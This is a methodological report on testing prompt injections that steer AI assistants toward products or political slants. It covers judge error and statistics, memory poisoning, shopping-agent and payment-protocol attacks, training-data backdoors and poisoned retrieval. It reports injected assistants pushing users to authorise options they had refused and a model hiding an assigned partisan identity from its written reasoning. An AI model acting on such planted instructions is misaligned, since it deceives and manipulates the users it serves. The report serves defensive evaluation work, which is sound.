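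The formula also shows that comparing against a baseline doesn't fully correct for the judge's errors. Suppose the judge in the Alder test recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 10% of failures as successes. It would report about 48% with the injection, which happens to be right, but 17% without it instead of 9%. The measured rise would be 31 points, not 39. When the error rates are the same in both conditions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, here 0.8. If injected answers read differently from clean ones, the error rates may differ too, so the tester should check the judge on each set separately.

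An attack can also work on the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that adversarial text can manipulate judges, and that their resistance depends heavily on the judge's prompt and underlying model. A judge may need the source page to spot a slanted summary, but a tester knows where the injection is and can remove it from the judge's copy.

Human checking is slow, so testers usually check only a sample by hand. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps, first checks the phone's final state and sends only ambiguous runs to a model judge. An expert reviewed 76 of those runs and agreed with the judge on 70. Wan and colleagues note, however, that a human annotator may accept a fabricated claim about an unfamiliar country because it sounds plausible. For a brand test, the sample should include answers that the judge scored as failures, so that the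 tester can find successful redirections that the judge missed. The checkers shouldn't know which answers came from injected pages.

### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two sets of scores question by question when both cover the same questions. Miller writes about comparing two models, but the same method works for one model under two conditions. In the Alder test, give each question a difference d of +1 if the answer switches to the brand, −1 if it switches away and 0 if nothing changes. The standard error of the average difference is

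$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

With 80 questions at +1, two at −1 and 118 at 0, the average is 0.39 and the standard error is 0.036. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, so the rise is 39 points, give or take about 7. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would widen that margin to about 8 points. Pairing helps more when the same questions tend to lead the model to mention the brand in both conditions.

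The calculation assumes 200 independent questions. If the tester wrote 40 questions and paraphrased each one five ways, the answers within each group will tend to be similar. In the worst case, where all five always agree, the tester effectively has only 40 observations, and the margin of error grows to about 16 points. Miller found that accounting for groups tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage. Testers usually correct for this by calculating the error from whole groups, or by resampling whole groups, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does.

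Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces random variation. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds in this example, because the choice of questions also adds random variation.

Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Suppose an assistant answers in one word and picks Alder 40% of the time and Birch 60%. At temperature zero it would always pick Birch, so the measured rate of Alder recommendations would be zero even though the model often recommends Alder in normal use.

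### Attacks that take several stages

To redirect an assistant through its memory, an attacker needs it to save the false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it. The write rate is the share of trials in which the assistant saves the injected goal, and the usage rate is the share in which the model acts on a goal that is already in its context. If each rate counts only the cases that survived the stage before, they multiply. With invented figures of 0.60 for writing, 0.90 for retrieval and 0.50 for usage,

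$$0.60\times0.90\times0.50=0.27$$

The attack therefore succeeds from start to finish in 27% of trials. Quoting the 50% usage rate alone would nearly double the apparent risk.

Multiplying the stage rates can give the wrong result if a tester measures the stages on different goals. Suppose half the goals are easy to plant but weak, so the assistant always saves them but acts on only 20% of those it retrieves. The other half are hard to plant but strong, so it saves 20% of them and acts on 80% of those it retrieves. The average rates for saving and acting are still 0.60 and 0.50, and the product is still 0.27, but the true end-to-end rate is only 0.16 because most of the memories the assistant retrieves contain weak goals.

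Pulipaka and colleagues still had a good reason to measure the stages separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of their injected action goals, too few to estimate a usage rate precisely. If the model had acted on nine of them, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 36% to 80%. So they tested retrieval and usage on the same 400 goals for every model and reported start-to-finish rates separately.

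### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that works 2% of the time would succeed at least once in 64 attempts with a probability of about 73%.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because some requests are much more vulnerable than others. A 2% average could mean that attacks succeed 20% of the time on a tenth of requests and never on the rest. Sixty-four attempts per request would then succeed at least once on nearly all of that tenth, for a total of about 10%. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests models on auditing work rather than attacks, shows how much the formula can overestimate. Claude Opus 5.5 passed a task on its first run 69% of the time. If runs were independent, it would have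 passed at least once in eight runs more than 99.9% of the time, but the actual figure was 87%, because the model kept failing the same tasks.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the chance of success varies across requests. In its tests on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A ranking of attacks based on single attempts can therefore be wrong when an attacker keeps trying.

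A simpler method is to try each request n times, count the c successes, and work out how often k attempts picked at random from those n would include at least one of them:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The tester then averages this over all the requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows by simulation that this estimate is unbiased, while putting a measured single-attempt rate into the earlier formula gives a biased estimate.

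The attempts also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that used the same attack text each time and ran the model at temperature zero, so a hundred attempts were close to one attempt repeated. It recommends reporting how many distinct responses the attempts produced.

Comparisons between attacks often ignore the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an evaluation in which one method scored 89% with 392 attempts per request and another scored 31% with one. In their own experiment on a Llama 2 model, repeating each request 50 times with no attack succeeded on 83% of requests, close to the 88% reported for the best jailbreak in an earlier study. Some researchers instead count an attack only if it keeps working when they repeat it, which lowers the success rate, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out.

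The right measure of success depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a password needs only one success, so the right measure is the chance of at least one success over many attempts. A company promoting laptops wants to influence as many shoppers as possible, so the share of answers that change matters more. The chance of at least one success is also misleading for brands, because an assistant may name the brand without being attacked. If it names the Alder in 9% of answers without an attack, it has a 99.8% chance of naming it at least once when asked 64 independent questions.

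### Ways a test can mislead

Several common faults can produce a precise-looking number that doesn't answer the tester's question.

- The tester uses fixed attack text, although real attackers can revise theirs. Against one defence, revised text raised Pulipaka and colleagues' write rate on Kimi K2.6 from 6.2% to 64.6%.
- The tester pools defended and undefended runs. One of Pulipaka and colleagues' tables gives GPT-5.4 a write rate of 42.7% for commercial goals, averaged over three attacks and five defence settings. With no defence, their strongest attack planted 99.4% of all the answer goals in that model. The average describes neither situation.
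- Some cells in the results table are tiny. An attack that fails 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate of 16%, by the Wilson interval, a method that works for small counts. Large counts can also hide small samples. One category in the same table has 150 trials for each model but only ten different goals.
- Goals and placement change together. If every brand goal is at the top of a page and every political goal is in a footnote, the tester can't tell whether the model resists politics or overlooks footnotes. Putting every goal in every position solves this.
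- The judge counts a mention as adoption. One moderation tool that Wan and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 34 responses from Llama 3, and 32 of them appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The equivalent mistake in a brand test would be to count a warning that a page is trying to promote the Alder. Nguyen and colleagues told their judge that noticing or quoting injected text is not enough, and that the text must influence what the agent does or decides.
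- The model never reads the injection. An agent may finish its task before it opens the page, and the tester then records resistance that nobody has tested. Most of the disagreements between judge and expert in *MobileWorldSafety* were about whether the agent had read the injected content at all.
- The tester makes many comparisons and reports the striking ones. Six kinds of goal give 15 pairs. If all six were equally effective and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 54% chance of at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. Standard corrections, such as Holm's method, allow for this, provided the tester counts every comparison, including the dull ones.

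## Redirecting a model towards a brand or product

A seller can try to make shopping assistants favour its laptops without having access to the assistants, because they read sellers' product descriptions and customers' reviews when comparing products. Suppose the maker of a laptop called the Alder hides an instruction in its description. For the attack to lead to a sale, the assistant's search has to bring up the page, the model has to move the Alder up its list or name it in the answer, and then the shopper has to act on the advice or an agent has to buy the laptop. An attack can succeed at one step and fail at the next, so a success rate means little unless the tester says which step it measures.

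### From the product page to the answer

Attackers can post on many of the sites that product searches return. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) collected search results for 225 products, and in 52% of cases the top result came from a forum, blog or other site open to public posting.

Search can also filter out an injected page before the model reads it. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks on Amazon product listings. One set-up guaranteed the doctored listing a place among ten search results, while in the other the search engine had to find it. In both, a model then reordered the ten listings and passed the top five to the model that wrote the recommendations. The targeted listings had started in tenth place, so without an attack they would not have reached that second model.

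A plain instruction to override the ranking put the product among the final three recommendations in about 44% of trials when it was guaranteed a place in the search results, but in only 15% when it wasn't. The added text made the listing a poorer match for the shopper's query, so the search engine often dropped it. Attacks that appended machine-optimised strings of tokens succeeded in under 3% of trials in both set-ups. Persuasive text written by a language model succeeded in 40% to 54% of trials with real search. Yin and colleagues used one small model, Qwen3-8B, for both reordering and recommending, so other systems may give quite different percentages. Still, a test that pastes the injected page straight into the model's context will overstate how often some attacks succeed.

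Once the model reads the page, an injection promoting a product is much more likely to succeed if the product fits the user's request. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two browser agents, each on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a working copy of an online shop. Some of the injections tried to make the agent buy a particular product. When that product was in the category the user wanted, the attack succeeded in 71% of runs with one agent and 79% with the other. When it was in a different category, the rates were 31% and 28%.

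The same-category attacks disrupted the user's own task in only about a tenth of runs, so a shop that checked only whether agents finished their tasks would miss most of these attacks. Some attacks also failed for reasons that had little to do with the agent resisting them. When Wang, Li and colleagues started one agent directly at the injected text instead of on the shop's homepage, the attack success rate rose from 71% to 97%, apparently because the agent no longer got lost on the way.

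### The test of Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol is a set of rules for AI agents that buy things on a person's behalf. The user cryptographically signs a series of records, called mandates, which set out what the user wants, what is in the basket and what the user will pay. The signatures show that nobody altered the order after the user signed it, but they can't show that the agent picked a suitable product, because the agent does that before the user signs for the basket.

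In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping system on the protocol, with four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it for outdoor basketball shoes ten times with clean product descriptions and ten times with an instruction in one description to rank that product first. The product came first in all ten attacked trials and in none of the clean ones. In six of the attacked trials, the ranking clearly went against the user's constraints, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so its position is harder to attribute to the injection.

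Ten trials are enough to show that the injection had an effect, but too few to give a precise rate. If the injection had made no difference and the trials were independent, a split this extreme would occur about once in 90,000 experiments. The 95% Wilson interval is 72% to 100% for ten successes out of ten, and 31% to 83% for six out of ten.

Those intervals cover only the random variation in one model's answers to one request. Repeating the request a thousand times would narrow them but wouldn't show what happens with laptops, another model or a differently worded instruction. Debi and colleagues also measured rank, and the user still had to approve the basket, so the 100% is not a rate of unwanted purchases. A shopper who had asked for a particular brand might well have noticed the wrong one.

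### From recommendation to authorisation

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) traces the effect through to the user's decision. It studies proactive assistants, which make suggestions without being asked each time and draw on the user's notes or past conversations. The attacker is a provider that controls only the text about its own product or service and knows nothing about the user. Its injection directs the assistant to keep recommending the provider's option, connect it to what the assistant knows about the user, and offer help with the next step. Because the assistant fills in the personal details, a provider can use the same approach on anyone.

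The test covered 24 kinds of decision, such as choosing a grocery membership or a piece of software. Each came with two user profiles and three versions of the options, which made 144 episodes per condition. The user chose from three options, and depending on the version, the provider's was better than the other two, roughly level with them or worse. It always met the user's essential requirements. Each attacked episode was paired with a neutral one that had the same user, facts and order of options and differed only in the provider's text. A second model played the user, and Wang, Wang and colleagues counted an authorisation only when that model explicitly chose the provider's option.

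They tested these decisions in three existing environments. In PARE, the assistant works alongside an active user in simulated apps and can read the user's notes. In TGL, a separate component decides whether the assistant should step in. In ProPerSim, the assistant retrieves memories of the user before making a suggestion.

With GPT-5 as the assistant and six models playing the user, average authorisation rose from 9.5% to 86.9% in PARE, from 15.9% to 62.8% in TGL and from 27.0% to 60.6% in ProPerSim. The researchers then kept GPT-5 as the user and tried five other assistants: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and GLM 5.1. The table gives the averages for those five.

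| Environment | Recommended, neutral text | Recommended, injection | Authorised, neutral text | Authorised, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 47.9% | 85.4% | 33.8% | 61.7% |
| TGL | 43.8% | 87.5% | 22.1% | 55.0% |
| ProPerSim | 45.8% | 90.4% | 27.1% | 53.8% |

The authorisation rate rose by 15 to 50 percentage points in all 15 combinations of assistant and environment. The rates for individual assistants are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests that each is based on 48 episodes. With that many, a rate near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the averages are much more reliable than any ranking of the five assistants.

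The injection also led simulated users to authorise options they would otherwise have turned down. With GPT-5 as the assistant and neutral text, no simulated user authorised the provider's option when it was the weaker one. With the injection, between 12.5% and 89.6% did, depending on the environment and the model playing the user.

Changing an injection can raise the recommendation rate but lower the authorisation rate. In PARE, with GPT-5 in both roles, an injection that only told the assistant to put the option forward led to authorisation in 43.8% of episodes. When the injection also asked for offers of follow-up help, recommendations rose from 81.3% to 97.9%, but authorisations fell to 34.0%. When it instead asked the assistant to link the option to the user's circumstances, authorisations rose to 79.9%. These effects depend on which model is the assistant. With Gemini 3 Pro as the assistant,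 the offers of help added more than the personal link did.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether longer sales pitches could explain the difference by replaying 43 of GPT-5's proposals to the simulated user in altered forms. The user accepted 55.8% of proposals without the personal link and 60.5% when these were expanded to more than twice their length. Shorter proposals with an accurate personal link were accepted 90.7% of the time. The user accepted none of the proposals built on the wrong configuration for the user, whatever their length.

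In a further test of 25 tasks, the provider's goals were less like shopping, and the assistant and user could exchange messages for up to five rounds. In one task, a software vendor wanted to publish a user's private thank-you note as a testimonial. Gemini 3 Pro, as the assistant, recommended agreeing. When the user refused, it suggested a narrower form of credit and asked the user to reconsider, but the user refused again. With GPT-5 in both roles, the assistant supported the provider's goal at some point in 92% of attacked conversations and 32% of clean ones, but the user gave full approval in only six of 25 attacked conversations, compared with two clean ones. With Gemini 3 Pro as the user, full approvals fell from one in the clean conversations to zero in the attacked ones.

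All these users were models, and people may be easier or harder to persuade. The study compared the injections with neutral text, so it doesn't show how much a provider gains by instructing the assistant instead of writing good advertising.

### Smears, and injections that backfire

An attacker can also help one product by harming another. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers a simple program that summarises product reviews and can't buy anything. A planted review could still raise a product's ranking or discredit its competitors. Most shopping experiments test only whether an attacker can promote a product.

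Wang, Li and colleagues are an exception. Their attacks on sellers, which included biased reviews, distorted ratings and cancelled orders, succeeded in 60% of runs with one agent and 57% with the other, compared with about 50% for attacks on the shopper. One test used a hostile review to try to make the agent cancel an order. With GPT-5, this worked in 56% of runs when the review's star rating matched its negative text and in 19% when the rating contradicted it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it worked in 86% of runs either way. Real attackers can choose a star rating that matches their text.

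A promotional injection can damage the brand it names. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) asked language models to recommend wireless earbuds from 40 Korean-language documents. Four of the documents were about the target, a lesser-known Edifier product, and one of those four contained an instruction to recommend it. The table shows how often the models put the target in their top two. It includes a version of the test that replaced the instruction with enthusiastic anecdotes and unsupported claims that the product was the best.

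| Model | Clean documents | Persuasive text | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% |

The instruction helped the brand with GPT-4o-mini, made no significant difference with Haiku, and hurt it with Sonnet and Opus. When Paeng replaced the document containing the instruction with a review of another brand, Opus still put the Edifier in its top two in 28% of trials. So adding the instruction hurt the brand more than replacing the review did, even though the other three Edifier documents were unchanged. When Paeng combined the instruction with persuasive text and other changes, Opus never chose the brand in 50 trials.

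This suggests that someone could hurt a rival brand by planting a clumsy promotional injection in a page about its product, making the assistant less likely to recommend it. Nobody has shown this working on a live shopping service; Paeng put the documents directly into the model's context. The effect also varied by brand. The same combined treatment cut Opus's recommendations of Apple earbuds by 34 points, but the 14-point fall for Samsung earbuds could have been chance. Paeng attributes the drop to safety training that makes the model treat the whole brand as untrustworthy, but the experiment can't isolate that cause.

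### Injection and optimisation for AI search

Marketers have long adjusted web pages to rank higher in search results. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the same practice aimed at AI assistants. In principle, a prompt injection gives the model an instruction, while optimised content gives it reasons to choose the product. For example, an instruction for AI systems to list the Alder first is an injection, but a statement that its battery lasts fourteen hours is not, even if the seller wrote it with AI systems in mind. The companies that Microsoft found planting mentions of themselves in assistants' memories were clearly using injections.

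A lot of text is harder to classify as either an injection or advertising. *E-GEO* (2025), a testbed for product descriptions, treats hidden ranking instructions and unverifiable superlatives as separate manipulations, but a seller can easily put both in one paragraph. *AgentLAB* (2026) describes a test in which inserted text led a shopping agent to pick a $49.99 item even though it had seen one for $13.71. The benchmark calls the inserted text an injection, but the published snippets praise premium products for lasting longer and read like ordinary advertising.

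Whether a description is honest also doesn't determine whether it contains an injection, because a true description can contain one and a fraudulent one can work without it. Luo and Chen replaced a real brand's name with an invented one in ordinary search results, adding no instructions. When the top three pages were altered, the twelve models they tested recommended the fake product in 13% to 74% of cases. In March 2026, Chinese state television exposed businesses that posted fake reviews and got a fake brand into AI assistants' top recommendations within hours.

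Instructions and persuasion can have opposite effects, as Paeng's results for Sonnet 4.6 show. The same model recommended Luo and Chen's fake products in 50% of cases. A model that penalises instructions may therefore be quite easy to mislead with text that contains none, and a tester who tried only instructions would conclude that it was safe.

Automatic detectors differ in what they flag as manipulation. Yin and colleagues found that three off-the-shelf filters missed most examples of the two most effective attacks, which relied on persuasive writing. In *GEO-Bench*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the opposite problem when they asked a model judge whether product descriptions were meant to influence a ranking system instead of informing a buyer. The judge could distinguish the originals from every kind of edit that improved a product's rank, including rewrites in styles that researchers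 class as legitimate optimisation. *SCI-Defense* (2026) tries to separate information from manipulation by instructing its judge to count a plainly stated safety certificate as the former and a pile of endorsements arranged to force a choice as the latter. This distinction is sensible but a matter of degree, and plenty of honest advertising would score somewhere in the middle.

Altered images can also steer a model towards a product without using any words. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that subtle changes to a picture of a candy watch made OpenAI's browsing agent recommend the watch as "more premium" than its competitors. Sellers can use the same technique to make a rival's product look worse. The usual definition of prompt injection doesn't cover this technique because the image contains no instruction.

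A tester can avoid much of this argument by labelling each text before the test according to whether it tells the model what to do, whether its claims are true, and whether a human shopper can see it. The test should also account for what competitors do. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that when only some brands used persuasive marketing language, the others received no recommendations. When every brand used it, the advantage nearly vanished and the model again recommended the best-known brand. A test in which only the Alder has optimised its page may therefore greatly overstate what the Alder would gain in a market where competitors have optimised theirs too.

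### What to record

For an invented brand, counting mentions may be enough. In Luo and Chen's test, 99% of the answers that named the fake product included it in their list of recommendations. With real brands, testers should count mentions and recommendations separately.

A product's rank after an edit should also be compared with its rank before, since 9% of the products that Nimase and colleagues targeted already came first. Models also rank products higher when they appear at certain positions in the input list, so the researchers shuffled each list into ten orders and took the median rank. The choice of evaluation script alone changed the measured gains five-fold.

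The tester should separately check the reasons an answer gives against the source pages. Luo and Chen found that answers promoting a fake product cited popularity or community opinion 1.5 to 11 times as often as answers in which the model resisted, and some described discussions that appeared nowhere in the pages. Accurate reasons can still be one-sided, so the tester should also note any important drawback the answer leaves out. A model's stated reasons also may not explain its choice. When Paeng had Opus check each document for injections before ranking the earbuds, it identified the injection every time and wrote in 96% of trials that it would judge the products on merit. Yet it put the Edifier in its top two in 4% of trials, compared with 72% when it reasoned through clean documents.

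If the agent can buy things, the record should show what it put in the basket, what the user approved and what it paid for. It should also show whether the purchase met the user's requirements and how much more it cost than the cheapest suitable option. Some agents make very poor purchases. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports on 6,156 shopping runs by nine models. Every model except Claude Opus bought an obviously fake deal at least once.

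Tests should also record whether the assistant tells the user that a page tried to influence it, which few of these experiments do. In Paeng's, Sonnet and Opus never refused to answer, and the brand dropped out of the list. That stops the promotion, but it leaves the shopper unaware that anyone tampered with the page, and it may hide a good product. An assistant that ignores the instruction, judges the Alder on its specifications and mentions the attempt serves the student better than one that drops the brand, but a test that counts only recommendations would give both the same score.

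## Redirecting a model towards a political view or belief

After choosing a laptop, the student might ask the assistant whether schools should start later in the morning. A campaigner on either side of the question could plant an instruction in an article that the assistant reads, as the maker of the Alder did, to slant the reply their way. A political slant is harder to detect than a product recommendation, because an answer can favour one side without saying which side is right.

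### What the attacker asks for

The simplest goal is to have the assistant take a stance, such as telling the student that schools should start later. A subtler goal is to have it use one side's framing in an answer that sounds neutral. The answer might weigh the arguments but call the current timetable "enforced sleep loss" throughout or, if the attacker opposes later starts, call the proposal "a burden on working parents". Attackers can also have the assistant discredit the other side, for instance by dismissing its research as unreliable, without recommending anything itself.

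Another approach is to give the model a false description of the user's views and let it tailor its answers to them. Greshake and colleagues tried this on Bing Chat in 2023, with injected text that described the user as a liberal in one version and as a conservative in the other. Both versions told the model to favour sources that agreed with the user and not to reveal the description.

This approach exploits sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) measured it on 30 highly partisan survey questions. A partisan cue about the person asking moved the answers about 13 times as far as a statement that the person was an ordinary American. The cue doesn't have to mention a party. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT's answers differed depending on whether a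 user's earlier statements resembled the views of Republican or Democratic voters. False memories can have a similar effect. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models sometimes adopted the framing of a planted belief when later asked about a related topic.

A model that adapts to a view the user really holds may be giving the user what they want. A tester should therefore include runs in which the user states the view directly. If the answers match those from runs in which an injection attributes the view to the user, the model gives an outsider's description of the user as much weight as the user's own words.

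### Why a slant is hard to score

People disagree about what a neutral answer looks like. If most studies favour a later school start, some readers will think equal space for both sides is fair, and others will call it misleading. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) doesn't require an agreed neutral answer. Its judge compares answers to the same type of request about two topics, one associated with the left and one with the right, and rates any difference in treatment from 0 to 2. This method works only if the two topics are comparable.

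A model's existing leanings also limit how far an attack can move the score. If a model already speaks well of a politician in 80% of its answers, an attack that praises the politician can raise that share by at most 20 percentage points, while one that criticises the politician can lower it by up to 80. Testing only one direction can therefore understate or overstate how readily the model adopts injected views.

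A model's political leaning also varies with the prompt. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that models' stances shift towards the politics implied by a question's wording, and *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that most runs moved slightly closer to the centre when the prompt included a reminder that the model was taking a political test. On some issues, though, models' stances hardly change. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), no model changed its stance on the oppression of Palestinians or the blockade of Qatar under any of four alternative ways of prompting.

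An answer may also report a view without endorsing it. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) draws this distinction in its rules for labelling users' prompts, which are useful for answers too. Mentioning a position is neutral, but presupposing it, or raising the opposite view only to rebut it, counts as taking a side. By those rules, "campaigners say a later start improves grades" is neutral, but "since early starts harm children, schools should consider their options" takes a side.

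Model judges tend to mistake neutral answers for ones that take a side. In *MEMORY Wins All*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked 5,160 of their judge's labels by hand and agreed with 94.2%. Of the labels they corrected, 88% were neutral answers that the judge had assigned to a side. Control cases help catch such errors. *Don't Change My View* (2025), which tests a way of auditing models for hidden slants, used 250 of its 1,000 prompt pairs as controls.

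A model's written reasoning may not reveal the slant, as it didn't in Paeng's earbud test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), GPT-3.5-turbo was told to answer as a member of a political party and hide that identity. The identity still influenced its answers but did not show in its written reasoning.

### Early work on training data and suggested prompts

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who tampers with a model's training data. They added examples that taught the model to behave as if every question about a chosen topic included an extra instruction, such as to describe Joe Biden negatively. Despite its name, the attack is not a prompt injection in the usual sense, because the prompts people later give the model contain nothing suspicious.

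They replaced 520 of the 52,000 training examples for Alpaca, a small open model, and asked the resulting model 200 questions on each topic. They also tested an ordinary injection by adding the instruction to each question they asked the clean model. The table shows how often answers had the tone the attacker wanted.

| Topic and desired tone | Clean model | Instruction added to the question | Altered training data |
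|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0% | 11% | 44.5% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 90.5% | 93% |
| Abortion, negative | 10% | 25.5% | 32% |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 61.5% | 73% |
| OpenAI, negative | 6% | 21% | 72% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82% | 93% | 97% |

Yan and colleagues concluded that abortion was the hardest of the three topics to shift and OpenAI the easiest. They suggested that models had been trained on far more text about abortion, which made their existing attitude harder to override. But that ranking comes from models trained on altered data to answer negatively. When the instruction was in the question instead, negative answers rose by about 15 points for both abortion and OpenAI. In the positive direction, abortion shifted the most, probably because the clean model gave the fewest positive answers about it. Three topics are also too few to show that political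 subjects are harder to shift than companies.

A year later, Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (*LLM Whisperer*, 2024) looked at services that suggest ready-made prompts. A dishonest service could reword a prompt so that the model mentions a particular brand, political party or nation more often. Lin and colleagues swapped words for synonyms in 524 prompts and collected 1,000 answers to each version from six open models. The prompts covered 77 product categories and 11 societal topics, such as which US president was the most influential.

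The new wording raised mentions of the target by as much as 78.3 percentage points, but the typical effect was much smaller. Among targets that a model already mentioned in 0.1% to 50% of its answers, the average gain ranged across models from 0.43 to 2.05 points for brands and from 0.26 to 1.68 points for societal topics. A mention can also be unfavorable, since one of the topics was which country has the worst record on women's rights.

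Lin and colleagues then showed 845 people prompts and answers from six product categories, choosing prompts for which the rewording had a large effect. People noticed the target brand more often in five categories and were more likely to pick it in four, and they rated most of the altered prompts and answers as equivalent to the originals. The researchers left out political topics to avoid upsetting participants, so the study doesn't show that the method changes anyone's politics. They also altered the user's own prompt rather than an outside document, and the altered prompts contained no instruction to favour anything.

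### Opinions planted in retrieved documents

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program picks passages from a collection of documents and passes them to the model. Most researchers who study how to slant such systems plant one-sided arguments and give the model no instruction. *FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares that approach with a plain prompt injection.

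One study used 30 questions from ProCon.org, a website that sets out arguments for and against public issues, and gave the model three passages per question. A judge scored each answer as opposed (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2), and any move in the attacker's direction counted as a success, including a move from opposition to neutrality. Injected instructions moved 8 of the 30 answers towards support in one test and 15 towards opposition in another. When the model was asked the same questions twice using documents without injected instructions, two or three answers shifted.

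When the target was support, eight answers moved towards it, but the average score rose by only 0.03, so moves in the other direction almost cancelled them out. When the target was opposition, 15 answers moved towards it, and the average shift was 0.47. With 30 questions, the gap between 8 and 15 could be chance. The injected instructions also didn't help the search program find the doctored passages, so some attacks may have failed because the model never read those passages. When the researchers instead used passages that argued for the chosen side and altered them to rank higher in the search, more than half of the answers moved towards that side, whether it was support or opposition.

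Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in *DiscourseFlip* whether a few planted documents could slant answers across a whole subject. They built sets of related questions around 40 topics, 11 of them political, with an average of 146 questions per topic. Planting ten documents per topic shifted 27% to 33% of the answers in the intended direction with one search program and 12% to 18% with two others. The answers came from two small open models, and these figures combine politics with sport, entertainment and social issues.

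The apparent success of these attacks can depend heavily on how it is measured. *Confundo* (2026) raised the share of negative answers to ProCon questions from 6% to 60% on Qwen3-8B. In the same test, the method of Chen and colleagues reached 10% at most, although it had changed the stance of over half of the answers in their own experiment. The two tests used different models, but *Confundo* also counted answers with a negative tone, while Chen and colleagues counted changes of stance. A tone classifier might label an answer negative because it describes exhausted teenagers in gloomy language, even if the answer supports a later school start.

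Like sellers, political attackers can post on many of the sites that assistants read. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that when commercial systems searched the web and wrote reports, 12.1% of their citations were to pages that the public can post on or edit. The 176 questions given to the systems weren't specifically political.

### Political instructions and planted opinions in newer models

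Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five open models to summarise transcripts of 100 videos from the floor of the US Congress. Some prompts were neutral, and others used liberal or conservative language to request a slant. A larger model rated the neutrality of each summary from 1 (extremely biased) to 5 (unbiased). The models averaged between 3.64 and 4.66 with neutral prompts, and between 1.20 and 2.46 with slanted ones.

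The two directions had similar effects on Llama 3 8B, which scored 1.11 with the liberal prompt and 1.29 with the conservative one. The larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.30 with the liberal prompt and 2.00 with the conservative one. The slanted summaries were also less accurate. On a separate five-point scale for sticking to the transcript, the smaller model's score fell from 4.87 to below 2 with both prompts.

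Panchagnula and colleagues also tried a more forceful prompt that ordered the model to drop its earlier instructions and call one side's arguments corrupt and dangerous. Models refused only about 7% of the 1,200 prompts evaluated. Yet three of the five models wrote more neutral first drafts under this prompt than under the milder one, so a more aggressive instruction doesn't always produce a stronger slant. The task format may matter too. *Political Plasticity* (2026) reports that simple political instructions in the system prompt had limited success when the model could answer only yes or no.

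In these experiments the slanted instruction was part of the prompt, which a model has good reason to follow. They show that models will write partisan summaries, but not that they would do so if the instruction came from a web page. The political evidence on this is much thinner than the commercial evidence. Apart from the memory experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, the nearest political equivalent to Paeng's earbud test is the comparison by Chen and colleagues, which used 30 questions and older open models. Benchmarks don't fill the gap. BIPIA, a widely used test of indirect injection, has a category for "misinformation & propaganda" but none for politics, as the catalogue by Damianakis and Psounis shows.

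Seo and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of politics and brands, although they planted opinions rather than instructions. They attacked OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's computer and keeps a memory. The attacker posts opinionated comments on social media, and the user installs a rigged add-on that summarises the feed and saves those comments to the agent's memory. The user later asks the agent about the subject of the comments. The averages below cover seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

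| Subject of the question | Took the planted side, clean memory | Took the planted side, planted comments | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs of competing brands | 24% | 99% | 75 points |
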